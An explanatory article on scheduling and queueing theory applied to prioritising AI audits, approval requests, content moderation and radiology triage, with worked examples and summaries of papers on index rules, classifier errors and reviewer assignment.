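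Switching takes time even when the reviewer finishes every session. Suppose B and D concern the same system, so doing D straight after B saves an hour of reading documentation. The order A, B, D, C, E, F then has a total weighted completion time of 203, compared with 211 for the order from Smith's rule, which puts C between B and D. A fixed score for D can't account for this saving, because D's length now depends on which review came before it. Lenstra and Shmoys exclude such cases from their book because they lead to the travelling salesman problem, the difficult task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

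### Due dates

Ordering sessions by *earliest due date first* keeps the largest lateness as small as possible. J. R. Jackson published this rule in 1955. It can also be proved by swapping neighbours. Suppose session k comes directly before session j, but j is due first. After a swap, j finishes earlier. Session k now finishes when j used to, but is due later, so it is less late than j was. The largest lateness therefore can't increase.

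The proof does not depend on the sessions' lengths. As Lenstra and Shmoys point out, the rule therefore minimizes the maximum lateness whatever those lengths are, provided the due dates are fixed and all sessions are ready at the start. The best order can be chosen without knowing the lengths, although how late the work will be still depends on them.

The rule ignores weights, however, so it can produce a poor schedule. Suppose only F has a due date, at hour 12. The table compares four orders.

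| Order | F finishes (nominal hours) | F finishes if B takes 10 hours | Weighted completion time (nominal hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 24 | 30 | 211 |
| F, A, B, C, D, E | 4 | 4 | 271 |
| A, B, F, C, D, E | 10 | 16 | 237 |
| A, F, B, C, D, E | 6 | 6 | 257 |

Scheduling the review with the earliest due date first gives the second order. The third order costs much less and also meets F's due date if every session takes its nominal hours, but F is late if B takes ten hours. Putting F before B removes that risk and adds 20 to the cost. A team would have to decide whether F's due date matters enough to justify the extra cost.

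Uncertainty also makes it less clear what a team should minimise. Suppose two reviews each have an even chance of being ten hours late and otherwise finish on time, so each is five hours late on average. The longer of the two delays also averages five hours if the reviews are always late together, but it averages 7.5 hours if their delays are independent. Baker and Trietsch credit Crabill and Maxwell with first noticing, in 1969, that minimising the largest average delay past a due date is different from minimising the average of the largest delay. The first goal suits a manager who wants no single project to be regularly late, while the second suits one who has to explain the worst delay of each month.

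Some teams may care more about how many reviews miss a common launch date. With known durations, choosing which reviews to finish in time is equivalent to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a limited space, which is hard to solve exactly for long lists. Lenstra and Shmoys show that random durations can make the problem easier. If durations follow exponential distributions, ordering reviews by weight per expected hour, highest first, minimises the expected total weight of the late reviews. But under an exponential distribution, a review that has already lasted six hours has as much work left, on average, as one that has just begun. Most audits don't behave this way, and the result need not hold for other distributions.

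A flexible plan helps when due dates are also uncertain. Lenstra and Shmoys consider three jobs that each take 2 or 8 hours and are due at hour 1 or hour 5, with each value equally likely. A fixed order finishes an average of 0.375 jobs on time. Choosing the next job after each one ends raises the average to 0.4375, and being able to abandon a job partway raises it to 0.6875.

### Release times and prerequisites

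Waiting can be worthwhile when reviews have different release times. Suppose E is ready now, but A concerns a model version that will arrive in an hour. If the reviewer does E immediately and without a pause, the weighted completion time of the two sessions is 50. Waiting an hour to do A first reduces it to 39. Starting E, pausing it for A and then returning reduces it to 36, but if getting back into E takes an extra hour, pausing is no better than waiting.

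No simple index solves this problem in general. Lenstra and Shmoys prove that minimising total completion time with release times is *NP-hard* even if all weights are equal, so no known method solves every large case quickly. If the reviewer can pause sessions without penalty and the weights are equal, it is optimal to always work on the session with the least time remaining. With unequal weights, the problem is NP-hard even if the reviewer can pause in this way.

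Due dates are easier to handle. If pausing is free, the reviewer should always work on the available session that is due first, which requires no knowledge of durations or future arrivals. Without pausing, this rule can cause extra lateness when a long session with a late due date starts just before an urgent one arrives. The maximum lateness then exceeds the best possible by less than the length of the long session. Splitting long audits into shorter parts would therefore limit the extra lateness, if the parts can be reviewed separately. For known durations, Lenstra and Shmoys report that computer searches have found exact solutions for lists of up to 10,000 jobs, so a realistic audit programme should pose little difficulty.

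Some sessions must also come after others. Suppose F checks the test environment that B will use, so F must come before B. F's low ratio would put it last, but B is urgent. The solution is to treat F followed by B as one session with weight 7 and length 8 hours. Its ratio is 7/8, between those of C and D, which gives the order A, C, F, B, D, E and a weighted completion time of 254. Putting F just before B's old position would give 257, and leaving F until after E, with B last, would give 275.

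Lenstra and Shmoys prove that repeated merging of this kind finds the best order when the prerequisites form separate chains, and they extend the result to trees and some more complicated networks. For arbitrary networks, minimising weighted completion time is NP-hard, but minimising the largest lateness remains easy. The planner sets each prerequisite's due date before those of the sessions that depend on it, then schedules the sessions in order of due date.

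## Ordering a live queue when the harm of waiting is uncertain

Smith's rule needs a complete list, but approval requests and flagged chatbot conversations keep arriving while the reviewers work. Often more arrive than the reviewers can check, so the order also determines which items nobody reviews. The harm an item does while it waits may be as hard to predict as how long its review will take.

### The two standard rules

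The *cμ rule* applies Smith's ratio to whatever is waiting. Here c is an item's weight and μ is the *service rate*, the number of such items a reviewer can finish in an hour. An approval request with a weight of 6 that takes half an hour scores 6 × 2 = 12. A transcript with a weight of 10 that takes two hours scores 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the request goes first even though the transcript does more harm per hour of waiting. A new arrival gets its own score and leaves the others unchanged.

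*When AI Is Not Enough* (Cai and Zychlinski) credits Cox and Smith with proving in 1961 that the rule is optimal for a single server if every hour of delay costs the same. If delay does more harm the longer it lasts, planners can use a generalised version, in which c is the harm that the next hour of waiting would add. Suppose c equals four times the hours waited if a request is urgent and just the hours waited if it is routine, and all reviews take equally long. A routine request that has waited eight hours (c = 8) then goes ahead of an urgent one that has waited one hour (c = 4). In a busy queue, routine requests wait about four times as long as urgent ones, but they can't wait forever.

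The generalised rule is close to optimal in *heavy traffic*, when reviewers have almost no idle time. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) found that Van Mieghem stated a key step without proof in the classic 1995 argument for this. Their proof of that step requires the harm per hour to keep rising at or above some fixed rate.

The *cμ/θ rule* is for queues in which items stop mattering if they wait long enough, perhaps because people stop viewing a post or a user cancels an agent's task. Items stop mattering at rate θ. If θ is 0.1 per hour, an unreviewed item stays relevant for ten hours on average and does c/θ, or 10c, of harm.

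Suppose two requests arrive every hour and the only reviewer has time for one. The first does 6 units of harm an hour and stays relevant for two hours on average. The second does 3 units an hour and stays relevant for ten hours on average. Under the cμ rule, the reviewer always takes the first, and the second does 30 units of harm on average. Under the cμ/θ rule, the reviewer takes the second, and the first does 12 units on average. If the reviewer had time for both, they should start with the first, because it does more harm per hour while it waits.

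Atar, Giat and Shimkin proved in 2010 that the cμ/θ rule is close to optimal with many servers. They assumed that the harm per hour is constant and that an item's chance of expiring in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has waited.

### When waiting reveals the harm

Both rules assume that the planner knows how harm builds up. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Caner Gocmen, Thodoris Lykouris, Deeksha Sinha and Wentao Weng, first released May 2025, revised August 2026) drops this assumption. In its opening example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and there is time to review only one item per period. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. Every unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. Half of the videos (BlueVideo) then do no more harm, while the other half (RedVideo) go viral and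 do 6 units in each of the next four periods. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart until the first period ends.

Under both standard rules, reviewers always choose the new video over the text. The video does more harm now (3 compared with 2), and its expected remaining harm is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 27 = 15, compared with 10 for the text. But half of these reviews go to videos that were about to become harmless, while every text goes unreviewed, which causes 10 units of harm per period.

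It is better to let each video wait one period, review it if it turns out to be red, and otherwise review a new text. Every video then does 3 units of harm and half the texts do 10, for an average of 8 units per period.

To turn this idea into a general rule, the paper replaces the limit on reviews with a price. Suppose the platform could buy a review at any time for γ units of harm. It could then decide about each item separately, like a skier choosing each day between buying skis and renting them for one more day. The lowest expected cost of an item in state i is

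V(i) = min{γ, c(i) + expected V in the next period}

where c(i) is the harm it does in this period if nobody reviews it. The second term in the brackets is the cost of not reviewing the item now, and the paper uses it as the item's index. Reviewers take the items with the highest index first. The paper calls this rule *Opportunity-adjusted Remaining Cost*.

The right value of γ is the harm that one more review would prevent. In the example, an extra review would go to a text that would otherwise do 10 units of harm, so γ is 10. For larger problems, the paper calculates γ from the average numbers of arrivals and available reviews.

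| Item | Harm this period | Expected remaining harm | Index when γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video known to be red | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| New text | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| New video | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Video known to be blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new video scores 8, which is 3 for this period plus half of 10, because there is an even chance that it will need a review next period. Its expected remaining harm of 15 is misleading because that figure applies only if nobody can review the video later. The index equals the harm in this period when the price is zero, as in the cμ rule, and the expected remaining harm when the price is very high, as in the cμ/θ rule.

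The paper proves that this rule's average harm exceeds the lowest possible by an amount that grows roughly with √N, where N is the size of the system. If more items arrive than reviewers can handle, total harm grows in proportion to N, so the excess shrinks towards zero relative to the total. This is reassuring only for enormous systems. With N = 1,000 and items that last at most five periods, the bound on the excess is at least ten million times the most harm that one item can do in a period, even though the queue can never hold more than 5,000 items. For smaller systems, the evidence has to come from simulations.

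### Simulations with YouTube views

The simulations use an index that is easier to compute. It multiplies the probability that a post violates the platform's policy by the sum of its views in the last period and a forecast of its remaining views, capped at a fixed number. The paper compares this index with three existing rules. LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability of violation alone. Meta has multiplied that probability by recent views, which resembles the cμ rule. The third rule, from work on a simulator of Meta's moderation system, multiplies the probability by a forecast of all remaining views and resembles the cμ/θ rule.

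The data were daily view counts for 14,041 YouTube videos, half of which were used to train the forecasts. About 100 items arrived in each period, and reviewers had time for 1% to 20% of them. The new rule led to at least 3.6% fewer views of policy-violating content than the two rules that use views. It could also match their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours, which here means fewer reviews, since every review in the model takes the same time.

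The view counts were the only real data. The simulation gave each video a random probability of violation, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and used that same probability to decide whether the video broke the rules. The risk scores were therefore perfectly calibrated and unrelated to a video's popularity. In further simulations, the advantage remained when the scores contained random errors, but it was smaller for synthetic data on advertisements.

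Better forecasts may also account for part of the advantage. The simulations set the cap at the 99th percentile of total views, about 9.9 million, regardless of the number of reviewers, instead of calculating a price. According to the paper, a cap makes it easier to train an accurate forecast because a few hugely popular videos no longer dominate the data. The results don't separate this benefit from that of waiting for more information. A version given the actual future views did much better, but the paper attributes this gap partly to uncertainty that even a perfect forecasting model couldn't remove.

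None of these results came from deployment on a live platform. Gocmen and Sinha work at Meta, and a research agreement between Meta and MIT funded the work. Independent tests with real violation labels would make the savings more convincing.

### When the AI's risk scores are wrong

Platforms often use an AI classifier to sort items before people see them. Because the classifier makes mistakes, applying the cμ rule with the weight of each item's predicted class can put the classes in the wrong order. Suppose dangerous outputs do 10 units of harm an hour, deceptive ones do 6, harmless ones do none, and every review takes an hour. If only 30% of the outputs flagged as dangerous are dangerous and the rest are harmless, the flagged outputs do 3 units an hour on average. If 80% of those flagged as deceptive are deceptive and the rest are harmless, they do 4.8 units an hour on average and should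 go first.

Lee and colleagues make this kind of correction using the classifier's *confusion matrix*, a table of how often it puts items of each true class into each predicted class. They prove that their rule is close to optimal for one reviewer in heavy traffic. In a simulated moderation queue with ten classes, it outperformed the best of 672 versions of a deep reinforcement learning system. They recommend choosing a classifier by its effect on the queue, because two classifiers with the same accuracy can delay the most harmful items by very different amounts.

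Lee and colleagues' proof requires stable arrival rates, a known confusion matrix and harm that accelerates with waiting. They consider these assumptions reasonable over the minutes or hours in which moderators work, but acknowledge that breaking news or a coordinated flood of toxic posts would violate them. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* objects that views are unpredictable and don't follow an accelerating curve. The confusion matrix can also be biased if the team estimates it only from reviewed items, since this leaves out the classifier's mistakes on the rest.

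An AI's sorting mistakes matter most when it clears a harmful item. Cai and Zychlinski model a radiology department where an AI sorts scans into suspected-positive and suspected-negative queues before radiologists check them. In one of their settings, 15% of patients are ill, and the AI correctly classifies 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 scans, it flags 220, including 85 false alarms, and clears 780, including 15 from ill patients. If the radiologists read all the flagged scans first, those 15 patients may wait a long time.

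Cai and Zychlinski adjust the cμ/θ rule by averaging the costs, review speeds and expiry rates over the correct and incorrect cases in each queue, then adding a reward for every AI error that a radiologist corrects. In one scenario, the reward for finding a missed illness is 15 times the reward for finding a false alarm. Even then, given the scenario's other numbers, the formula prioritizes the cleared scans only if the AI catches fewer than about a quarter of ill patients, so with any AI accurate enough to be useful, the missed patients stay in the slower queue.

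The model can also limit waiting times, but the limits apply to the average over all ill patients. If flagged scans wait one hour and cleared scans wait 20, the average ill patient waits 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 hours. A three-hour limit on the average would therefore allow the 15 missed patients to wait 20 hours each. A maximum wait for every cleared scan would protect them better. Cai and Zychlinski cite an earlier simulation of chest X-ray reading that used such a maximum.

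These results are calculations with assumed costs and speeds, not measurements from a hospital. Because the calculations reward corrections, a less accurate AI can raise the total benefit by giving radiologists more errors to correct. The totals are therefore useful for comparing ways to order the scans but not for choosing between AI systems.

The model assumes that radiologists correct every AI error but may take longer over those cases because the AI's answer has influenced them. If they take 2.2 times as long over those cases, the department may do better without AI triage.

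### Deciding what enters the queue

When most items will never get a review, choosing which ones enter the queue can matter more than ordering them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), an earlier version of *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, reports that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. In the paper's model, the AI first decides whether a new post stays up for now (classification). It then decides whether to send the post to a human (admission) and which waiting post the reviewers should check next (scheduling). A review reverses the classification if it was wrong.

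A post's average predicted harm can be low even when it carries a large risk. Platforms commonly choose posts for human review by this average, admitting those that fall between two fixed thresholds, on the theory that borderline cases need people most. Suppose a type A post is equally likely to do 1 unit of harm a day or 1.2 units of good. A type B post has a 20% chance of doing 10 units of harm a day and otherwise does 5 units of good. Both do more good than harm on average, so the AI should leave them up. Type A is much closer to the borderline, with an average benefit of 0.1 units a day compared with 2 for type B. But leaving up a type A post causes an average of 0.5 units of avoidable harm a day, compared with 2 for type B, so reviewing a type B post is four times as valuable.

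Lykouris and Weng multiply this avoidable harm by how long people will go on viewing the post, then compare the result with the number of similar posts already waiting. If people will view both types of post for ten days, the totals are 5 for type A and 20 for type B. With the simplest weighting, the system admits another post only while fewer than five of its type are waiting for type A, or fewer than 20 for type B. A post therefore needs a higher total to be admitted when more posts of its type are waiting. Reviewers next check the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how quickly they can check each type.

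Each review also supplies a label that helps the AI classify later posts. If the AI wrongly rates a type of post as harmless, it will never send one for review, so it will never get the labels that would correct the mistake. The usual remedy in machine learning is to assume that a review is as valuable as the data allow, so that the system sends uncertain types for review more often. Lykouris and Weng show that this isn't enough, because it accounts for the benefit of correcting the current post but not for the value of its label for future ones. They add a separate queue for posts of types that the AI might be misclassifying. Posts in this queue get priority, but it can hold only one at a time, which limits how much of the reviewers' time goes to learning.

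Their main theoretical result bounds the loss under their admission rule relative to an idealised system with the same number of reviewers but no waiting. The loss grows at most with the square root of how long posts last, so making posts last 100 times as long would multiply the bound by ten. If the AI decides everything alone, or if the system relies only on human reviewers, the loss can grow in direct proportion to how long posts last. The model assumes that reviewers are always right, which is a safer assumption for a short post than for an eight-hour audit.

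### Queues of AI reviews

For an agent already in use, the nearest equivalent to a view count is probably the number of tasks it performs or the amount of money it handles. A team can log both, but they are weaker measures of harm, because deleting one customer's database may do more damage than a thousand wrong answers. Risk may also rise with usage, since attackers have more reason to target a widely used agent. Multiplying a risk score by a usage count would then understate the danger of the most widely used agents.

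The weight of an approval request depends on what happens while it waits. The harm of waiting is lost work if an agent's change stays blocked until somebody approves it, or whatever damage the change does in the meantime if it is already live. A team should therefore decide whether changes are blocked or live by default, the equivalent of Lykouris and Weng's classification decision, before it sets any weights.

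Before a launch, there are no users to harm, and delay mainly leaves engineers less time to fix what the audit finds. Losing that time probably matters more as the launch date approaches, which suits the generalised cμ rule. If every audit must happen before the launch, no audit expires and there is no reason to use the cμ/θ rule.

Rough weights may be good enough for the cμ rule, because it uses them only to rank items. If two one-hour reviews have weights of 6 and 5, doing them in the wrong order adds one unit of harm. If the weights are 6 and 1, the wrong order adds five units, but a team is less likely to confuse them. Scoring harm on a scale with four or five widely spaced levels would prevent most of the serious mistakes.

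The opportunity-adjusted index needs much more information. The simulations used forecasts trained on about 7,000 videos, and few audit teams will have records of that many incidents. The model also assumes that every review takes the same amount of time. A natural extension would assign a value to each reviewer-hour and divide each item's index by its expected hours, but the paper's proof doesn't cover this.

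The idea behind the index is useful even without a forecast. Suppose a new agent runs for a day with 50 test users before its general release. The first day's logs may show whether it needs a long audit, so the team can spend that day reviewing something else. This makes sense only if the agent can do little harm on the first day. In the example with texts and videos, waiting is better as long as a new video does less than 5 units of harm in its first period. Above that, reviewers should check new videos at once. They should also check an agent at once if it could make an irreversible payment on its first day.

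Audit teams that rank work by an AI's suspicion scores have the same problem with low-scoring items that the radiologists had with scans the AI cleared. A maximum wait protects these items only if reviewers can eventually reach everything. Otherwise, the team can reserve some time to check low-scoring items at random. This also provides labels that aren't biased by the classifier's choices, but the checks find few problems. At the rate in the radiology example, where 15 of 780 cleared scans belonged to ill patients, a team would need about 120 random checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

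## Dividing reviews among shared reviewers

An index rule can determine which review comes next, but a team also has to decide who does it. Skills, security clearances, calendars and conflicts of interest limit the choice, and some sessions need two people. The simplest case is the list of six sessions with both reviewers available again.

### The assignment as a mixed-integer programme

A planner can write the whole problem as a *mixed-integer programme*, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and solve it with standard software. Here the whole numbers are yes-or-no decisions. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if reviewer i does session j and 0 otherwise, and let yⱼₖ be 1 if session j comes before session k and 0 if it comes after. The other unknowns are the start Sⱼ and finish Cⱼ of each session. The software then minimises Σ wⱼCⱼ under these constraints:

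| Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|
| Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = nⱼ | Session j gets the number of reviewers it needs, usually one |
| xᵢⱼ = 0 for each forbidden pair | Nobody does a session without the skill or clearance for it, or with a conflict of interest |
| Sⱼ ≥ rⱼ | No session starts before its release time rⱼ |
| Cⱼ ≥ Sⱼ + pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ for every i | A session lasts the pᵢⱼ hours its reviewer needs, or as long as the slower of two reviewers needs |
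| Sₖ ≥ Cⱼ − M(3 − xᵢⱼ − xᵢₖ − yⱼₖ) for every i | Nobody does two sessions at once |

In the last line, M is a number larger than the length of any sensible plan. If reviewer i does both sessions and j comes first, the bracket is zero, so k can't start until j has finished. Otherwise the bracket is at least 1 and the constraint has no effect. A mirror-image constraint covers the case where k comes first. To plan around a reviewer's leave, the planner can add a dummy session that has a fixed start and can only be done by that reviewer. To find the smallest makespan, the software minimises a number T that must be at least as large as every Cⱼ.

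Such requirements can quickly use up a team's spare time. If session B needs both reviewers for its four hours, the total rises from 24 hours to 28, which is all the team has. The work still fits if both reviewers do B first, then one does A, C and D while the other does E and F. Now suppose that B needs only one person, but the first reviewer built the systems in B, D and E and so can't audit them. The second reviewer must then do all three, which takes 15 hours, but has only 14 available. No plan fits, even though the first reviewer has only 9 hours of work and utilisation is still 86%.

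### Why an even split is hard to find

Finding the smallest makespan is NP-hard even with two interchangeable reviewers and known review durations. A method that always found it could also be used to determine whether any list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and no known method does this quickly for every list.

Six sessions can be split between two reviewers in 32 ways, if it doesn't matter who gets which share. Two of these splits give each reviewer 12 hours: A, B and E with C, D and F, or A, E and F with B, C and D. Each reviewer can do their three sessions in any order, and the two can swap shares, so 144 of the 5,040 possible schedules have a makespan of 12 hours. The lowest weighted completion time is 133 for the first split and 137 for the second. The first split gives B and E, the sessions with the largest possible overruns, to the same reviewer, which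 matters if the plan has to allow for overruns.

A hundred sessions can be split between two reviewers in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, but a planner doesn't have to try them all. For a fixed number of reviewers, Lenstra and Shmoys recommend dynamic programming. With two reviewers, the planner goes through the sessions one at a time and records every total number of hours that the first reviewer could have been assigned so far. If the hundred sessions add up to 500 hours and the planner works in quarter-hours, there are at most 2,001 totals to record, and the calculation takes about 200,000 steps. Each extra reviewer multiplies the number of combinations of totals, so this works only for small teams.

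Minimizing total completion time is easier when all weights are equal. A planner can then find the best schedule quickly, even if each reviewer has a different speed for each session. A reviewer's last session adds its length to the total once, the one before it adds its length twice because it also delays the last, and so on. The planner can therefore match sessions to positions, counted from the end of each reviewer's share, and standard methods solve this matching problem exactly. Unequal weights make the problem NP-hard again, even for two identical reviewers.

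### List scheduling and longest-first

*List scheduling* is much simpler. The planner puts the sessions in a list, and each reviewer takes the next one when they become free. R. L. Graham proved that with m interchangeable reviewers, the makespan is at most 2 − 1/m times the smallest possible, whatever the order of the list.

The proof looks at the session that finishes last. Say it starts at time S and takes p hours. Nobody can be idle before S, because an idle reviewer would have taken this session. The reviewers have therefore done at least mS hours of other work, so S is at most (total hours − p)/m. The makespan is S + p, which gives

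makespan ≤ total hours/m + (1 − 1/m) × p

Every plan takes at least total hours/m and at least p. Replacing both terms with the smallest possible makespan therefore gives the factor of 2 − 1/m.

The worst case is a long session at the end of the list. Suppose five reviewers have twenty one-hour sessions followed by one of five hours. Everybody works for four hours, and then one person does the long session alone until hour 9. If that person had started with it, the other four could have shared the rest, and everything would have finished at hour 5.

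Starting with the longest sessions avoids this. The *longest-first* rule has a guarantee of 4/3 − 1/(3m), which is 7/6 for two reviewers, compared with 3/2 for an arbitrary list. To prove it, Lenstra and Shmoys drop any sessions listed after the last-finishing one, since these don't affect the makespan. If the last-finishing session takes at most a third of the best makespan, the guarantee follows from the inequality above. If it takes longer, no reviewer has time for more than two sessions in the best plan, and longest-first then finds a best plan. Two reviewers can do as badly as 7/6 when the sessions take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours. Longest-first takes seven hours, but giving both three-hour sessions to one reviewer and the rest to the other takes six.

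For the six sessions, longest-first gives a 12-hour plan. It assigns E and D first, then B and F, which are equally long, and the order of B and F determines which of the two even splits results. The rule leaves the urgent session A until last, so the weighted completion time is 191 for the first split or 186 for the second. But once the sessions are divided, each reviewer can do their share in Smith's order, which lowers the total to 133 or 137 without changing the makespan.

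For two reviewers, Lenstra and Shmoys also describe a *differencing* method that has the same guarantee of 7/6 but usually does much better. It assigns the two longest sessions to different reviewers, replaces them with one imaginary session whose length is the difference between theirs, and repeats. Here too, it gives each reviewer 12 hours.

### Fixed assignments, shared lists and adaptive policies

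When durations are uncertain, it matters how much the team can change the plan after work starts. Under a *fixed assignment*, each reviewer keeps the sessions they were originally given. Under a *fixed list*, the sessions stay in a set order, and each goes to the next free reviewer. Under a *fully adaptive* policy, the team can give a free reviewer any waiting session, using everything it has learned so far.

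Smith's order, A to F, is a good list for the example. If every session takes its nominal hours, this list produces plan 2, which has the smallest possible weighted completion time. Suppose instead that B takes either four hours or ten and every other session takes its nominal hours. The adaptive policy in the table is meant to minimize the makespan.

| Policy | Makespan if B takes 4 hours | Makespan if B takes 10 hours | Weighted completion time if B takes 10 hours |
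|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assignment (plan 2) | 13 | 19 | 195 |
| Fixed list, A to F | 13 | 16 | 185 |
| Fully adaptive | 12 | 15 | 200 |

If B overruns, most of the improvement in makespan comes from the shared list. At hour 5, the first reviewer has finished A and C and takes D because the second is still reviewing B.

Under the adaptive policy, the first reviewer does E straight after A. If B ends at hour 4, the second reviewer then does C and D, the first does F after E, and both finish at hour 12. If B is still running at hour 4, the team knows that it will last until hour 10. The first reviewer then does C and F after E, the second does D after B, and both finish at hour 15. Two reviewers cannot finish 30 hours of work any sooner, but this exceeds the 14 hours each has. The weighted completion time is also higher than under the other two policies, mainly because C has to wait for E.

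Assigning sessions from a list requires no duration estimates, so Graham's guarantee holds however long the sessions take, provided any reviewer can do any session. The longest-first guarantee doesn't apply when the planner has only estimates, because the sessions may then be in the wrong order.

Fixed assignments lack this protection. *Stochastic Load Balancing on Unrelated Machines* (2019) gives an example with m reviewers and m² jobs, each of which takes one hour with probability 1/m and otherwise no time. With ten reviewers, this resembles 100 approval checks of which about ten need a real investigation. If each person is assigned ten checks in advance, someone will probably get two or three of the investigations, and the expected makespan is about 2.6 hours. With a shared list, it is about 1.4 hours. With 100 reviewers and 10,000 checks, the expected makespan is about 4.2 hours for the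 fixed assignment and 1.5 hours for the shared list.

Sagnol and Schmidt genannt Waldschmidt (2021), in *Restricted Adaptivity in Stochastic Scheduling*, acknowledge that some applications need fixed assignments. A review team might want them because people need time to prepare or because arranging system access takes days. The paper studies policies that allow only limited adjustment. With m reviewers, the loss from a fixed assignment can grow like log m/log log m, but a little adaptivity reduces this to log log m. These formulas describe very large teams, so they don't show how much a team of five would gain from reassigning work once a week.

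The loss is also limited if the team can work overtime. *Stochastic Extensible Bin Packing* (2020), motivated by surgery scheduling, minimizes the total of everyone's regular hours plus any overtime. The best fixed assignment's total is at most 1 + 1/e, or about 1.37, times that of the best adaptive policy, however variable the durations are. If each reviewer in the example has a 14-hour allotment and B takes ten hours, the fixed assignment needs five hours of overtime, for a total of 33 hours, and the list needs two, for a total of 30.

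### Ordering by expected duration

Ordering by weight per expected hour works for one reviewer but can fail with two, because it ignores how much a review's duration might vary. Suppose two of three equally weighted reviews take five hours each, and the third is equally likely to take one hour or ten, for a mean of 5.5. Ordering by expected duration puts the uncertain review last and gives an expected total completion time of 20.5 hours. Starting it alongside one of the others reduces that to 18.5. If it turns out to be short, its reviewer is free after an hour to do the remaining five-hour review, and if it is long, the other reviewer can do that one. A reviewer working alone would do better to leave the uncertain review until last, because nobody else can take the remaining work if it runs long.

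The possible loss depends on Δ, an upper limit on each review's variance divided by its squared mean. When durations are known, Δ is zero, and Smith's order can be up to (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21, times the best weighted completion time. *Generalizing the Kawaguchi-Kyan bound to stochastic parallel machine scheduling* (2018) extended this result to random durations with a limit that grew in proportion to Δ. *Via a New LP Relaxation* lowers it, when Δ is greater than 1, to

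1 + (1 + Δ)/(3 + √(7 + 2Δ))

This grows only with the square root of Δ. The table applies both limits to four kinds of review.

| Review times | Δ | 2018 limit | 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.6 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| One in 100 needs an investigation, the rest take almost no time | 99 | 17.7 | 6.8 |

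For ordinary audits, ordering by expected duration is at most 27% to 44% worse than the best policy, and usually less. The newer result matters for work like that in the last row, where most checks are trivial and a few are very long. Its bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because in some cases the loss does grow with √Δ. For any rule that gives each review a fixed score, there are cases where the loss grows at least as fast as the fourth root of Δ.

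Fixed assignments can do much worse than adaptive policies. *An Improved Greedy Algorithm for Stochastic Online Scheduling on Unrelated Machines* (2022) cites cases where the expected weighted completion time of the best fixed assignment is at least Δ/2 times that of the best adaptive policy. If Δ is 99, that is a factor of about 50. If Δ is 0.43, the factor is about 0.2, which is uninformative because no fixed assignment can beat the best adaptive policy. This result therefore gives a team little reason to avoid dividing up a dozen audits in advance, but good reason to use a shared list for a stream of approval requests.

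A small team may also avoid the worst cases of ordering reviews by expected duration. The known examples of these cases use more machines as Δ grows, and it is an open question whether the loss has a limit independent of Δ when the number of machines is fixed.

### Scheduling 71 auditors

All these guarantees assume interchangeable reviewers. In practice, the constraints can be so tight that simple rules produce no valid schedule. Motl and Kordík tried greedy methods and a genetic algorithm on their accounting firm's data before turning to integer programming, and neither produced a schedule that met every requirement.

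The programme has a yes-or-no variable for each combination of auditor, task and starting day. An auditor does at most one task a day and finishes it before beginning another. The programme adds up penalties for travel, for using someone of the wrong seniority, and for sending many different people to the same client, since each needs time to learn the work. It can also assign tasks to imaginary auditors at a high penalty, and the number it uses shows how many people the firm would have to hire.

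For 71 auditors and 47 client engagements, listing every combination would have taken about 219 million variables. Motl and Kordík left out combinations that broke a rule, such as giving an auditor a task they couldn't finish in time, and needed only 245,455. The software then took 44 minutes on a laptop, compared with 37 hours when they kept the forbidden combinations and gave them a large penalty instead.

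An experienced scheduler had spent 24 working hours making the plan by hand. The computer's plan broke no availability rules and needed two new auditors instead of three. Updating it took four minutes instead of a working day, and the programme penalised changes so that an update wouldn't disrupt everyone's work. Collecting the data still took 38 hours, which is probably the larger obstacle for a team with only a dozen audits to plan. Motl and Kordík compared the plans on paper, so their results don't show which would have worked better when audits ran late. They allowed for uncertainty only by favouring earlier start dates.

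### Sharing one operator among several robots

*Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) studies a different kind of sharing, in which one human operator assists several robots. Each robot has a fixed sequence of tasks that it can do alone or, usually faster, under the operator's control. The operator can help only one robot at a time and can't join a task that has already started. The aim is to choose which tasks the operator helps with, and in what order, so that the last robot finishes as early as possible.

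The problem is NP-hard, so they developed a method that improves a plan step by step. It first finds the robot that will finish last and adds operator help on the task where that help saves the most time. When no such addition improves the plan, it looks for gaps in which the operator is waiting for a robot to reach its next task. Helping that robot with an earlier task makes it arrive sooner, which frees the operator sooner for the other robots. The method then returns to the first step, and stops when neither step improves the plan.

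The tests used random cases with two to four robots and 5 to 11 tasks each. For the largest cases, exact software took 109 seconds on average, while the new method took less than a hundredth of a second. For every size, the makespan of the new method's plan was within 5% of the best possible in over 90% of cases. Without help, the robots took about 21% longer than under the best plan, so a plan that is 5% too long loses about a quarter of the benefit the operator could have provided.

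These were simulations with known task times and no human participants. The model suits an AI agent that can continue without help better than one that must stop for approval. But looking for gaps is still useful. If an auditor is about to wait for an agent's logs, answering that agent's question earlier may be the best way to speed up a different audit.

Cai's later thesis, *Online Scheduling of Operator Assistance for Multi-Robot Teams with Uncertain Robot Capabilities* (2023), made the task times random. Its policy updates the schedule after only some tasks, depending on what it has observed. The policy performed about as well as replanning after every task and needed far less computing. A review team would save little computing time this way, but would spare its reviewers from preparing for sessions that then go to someone else.

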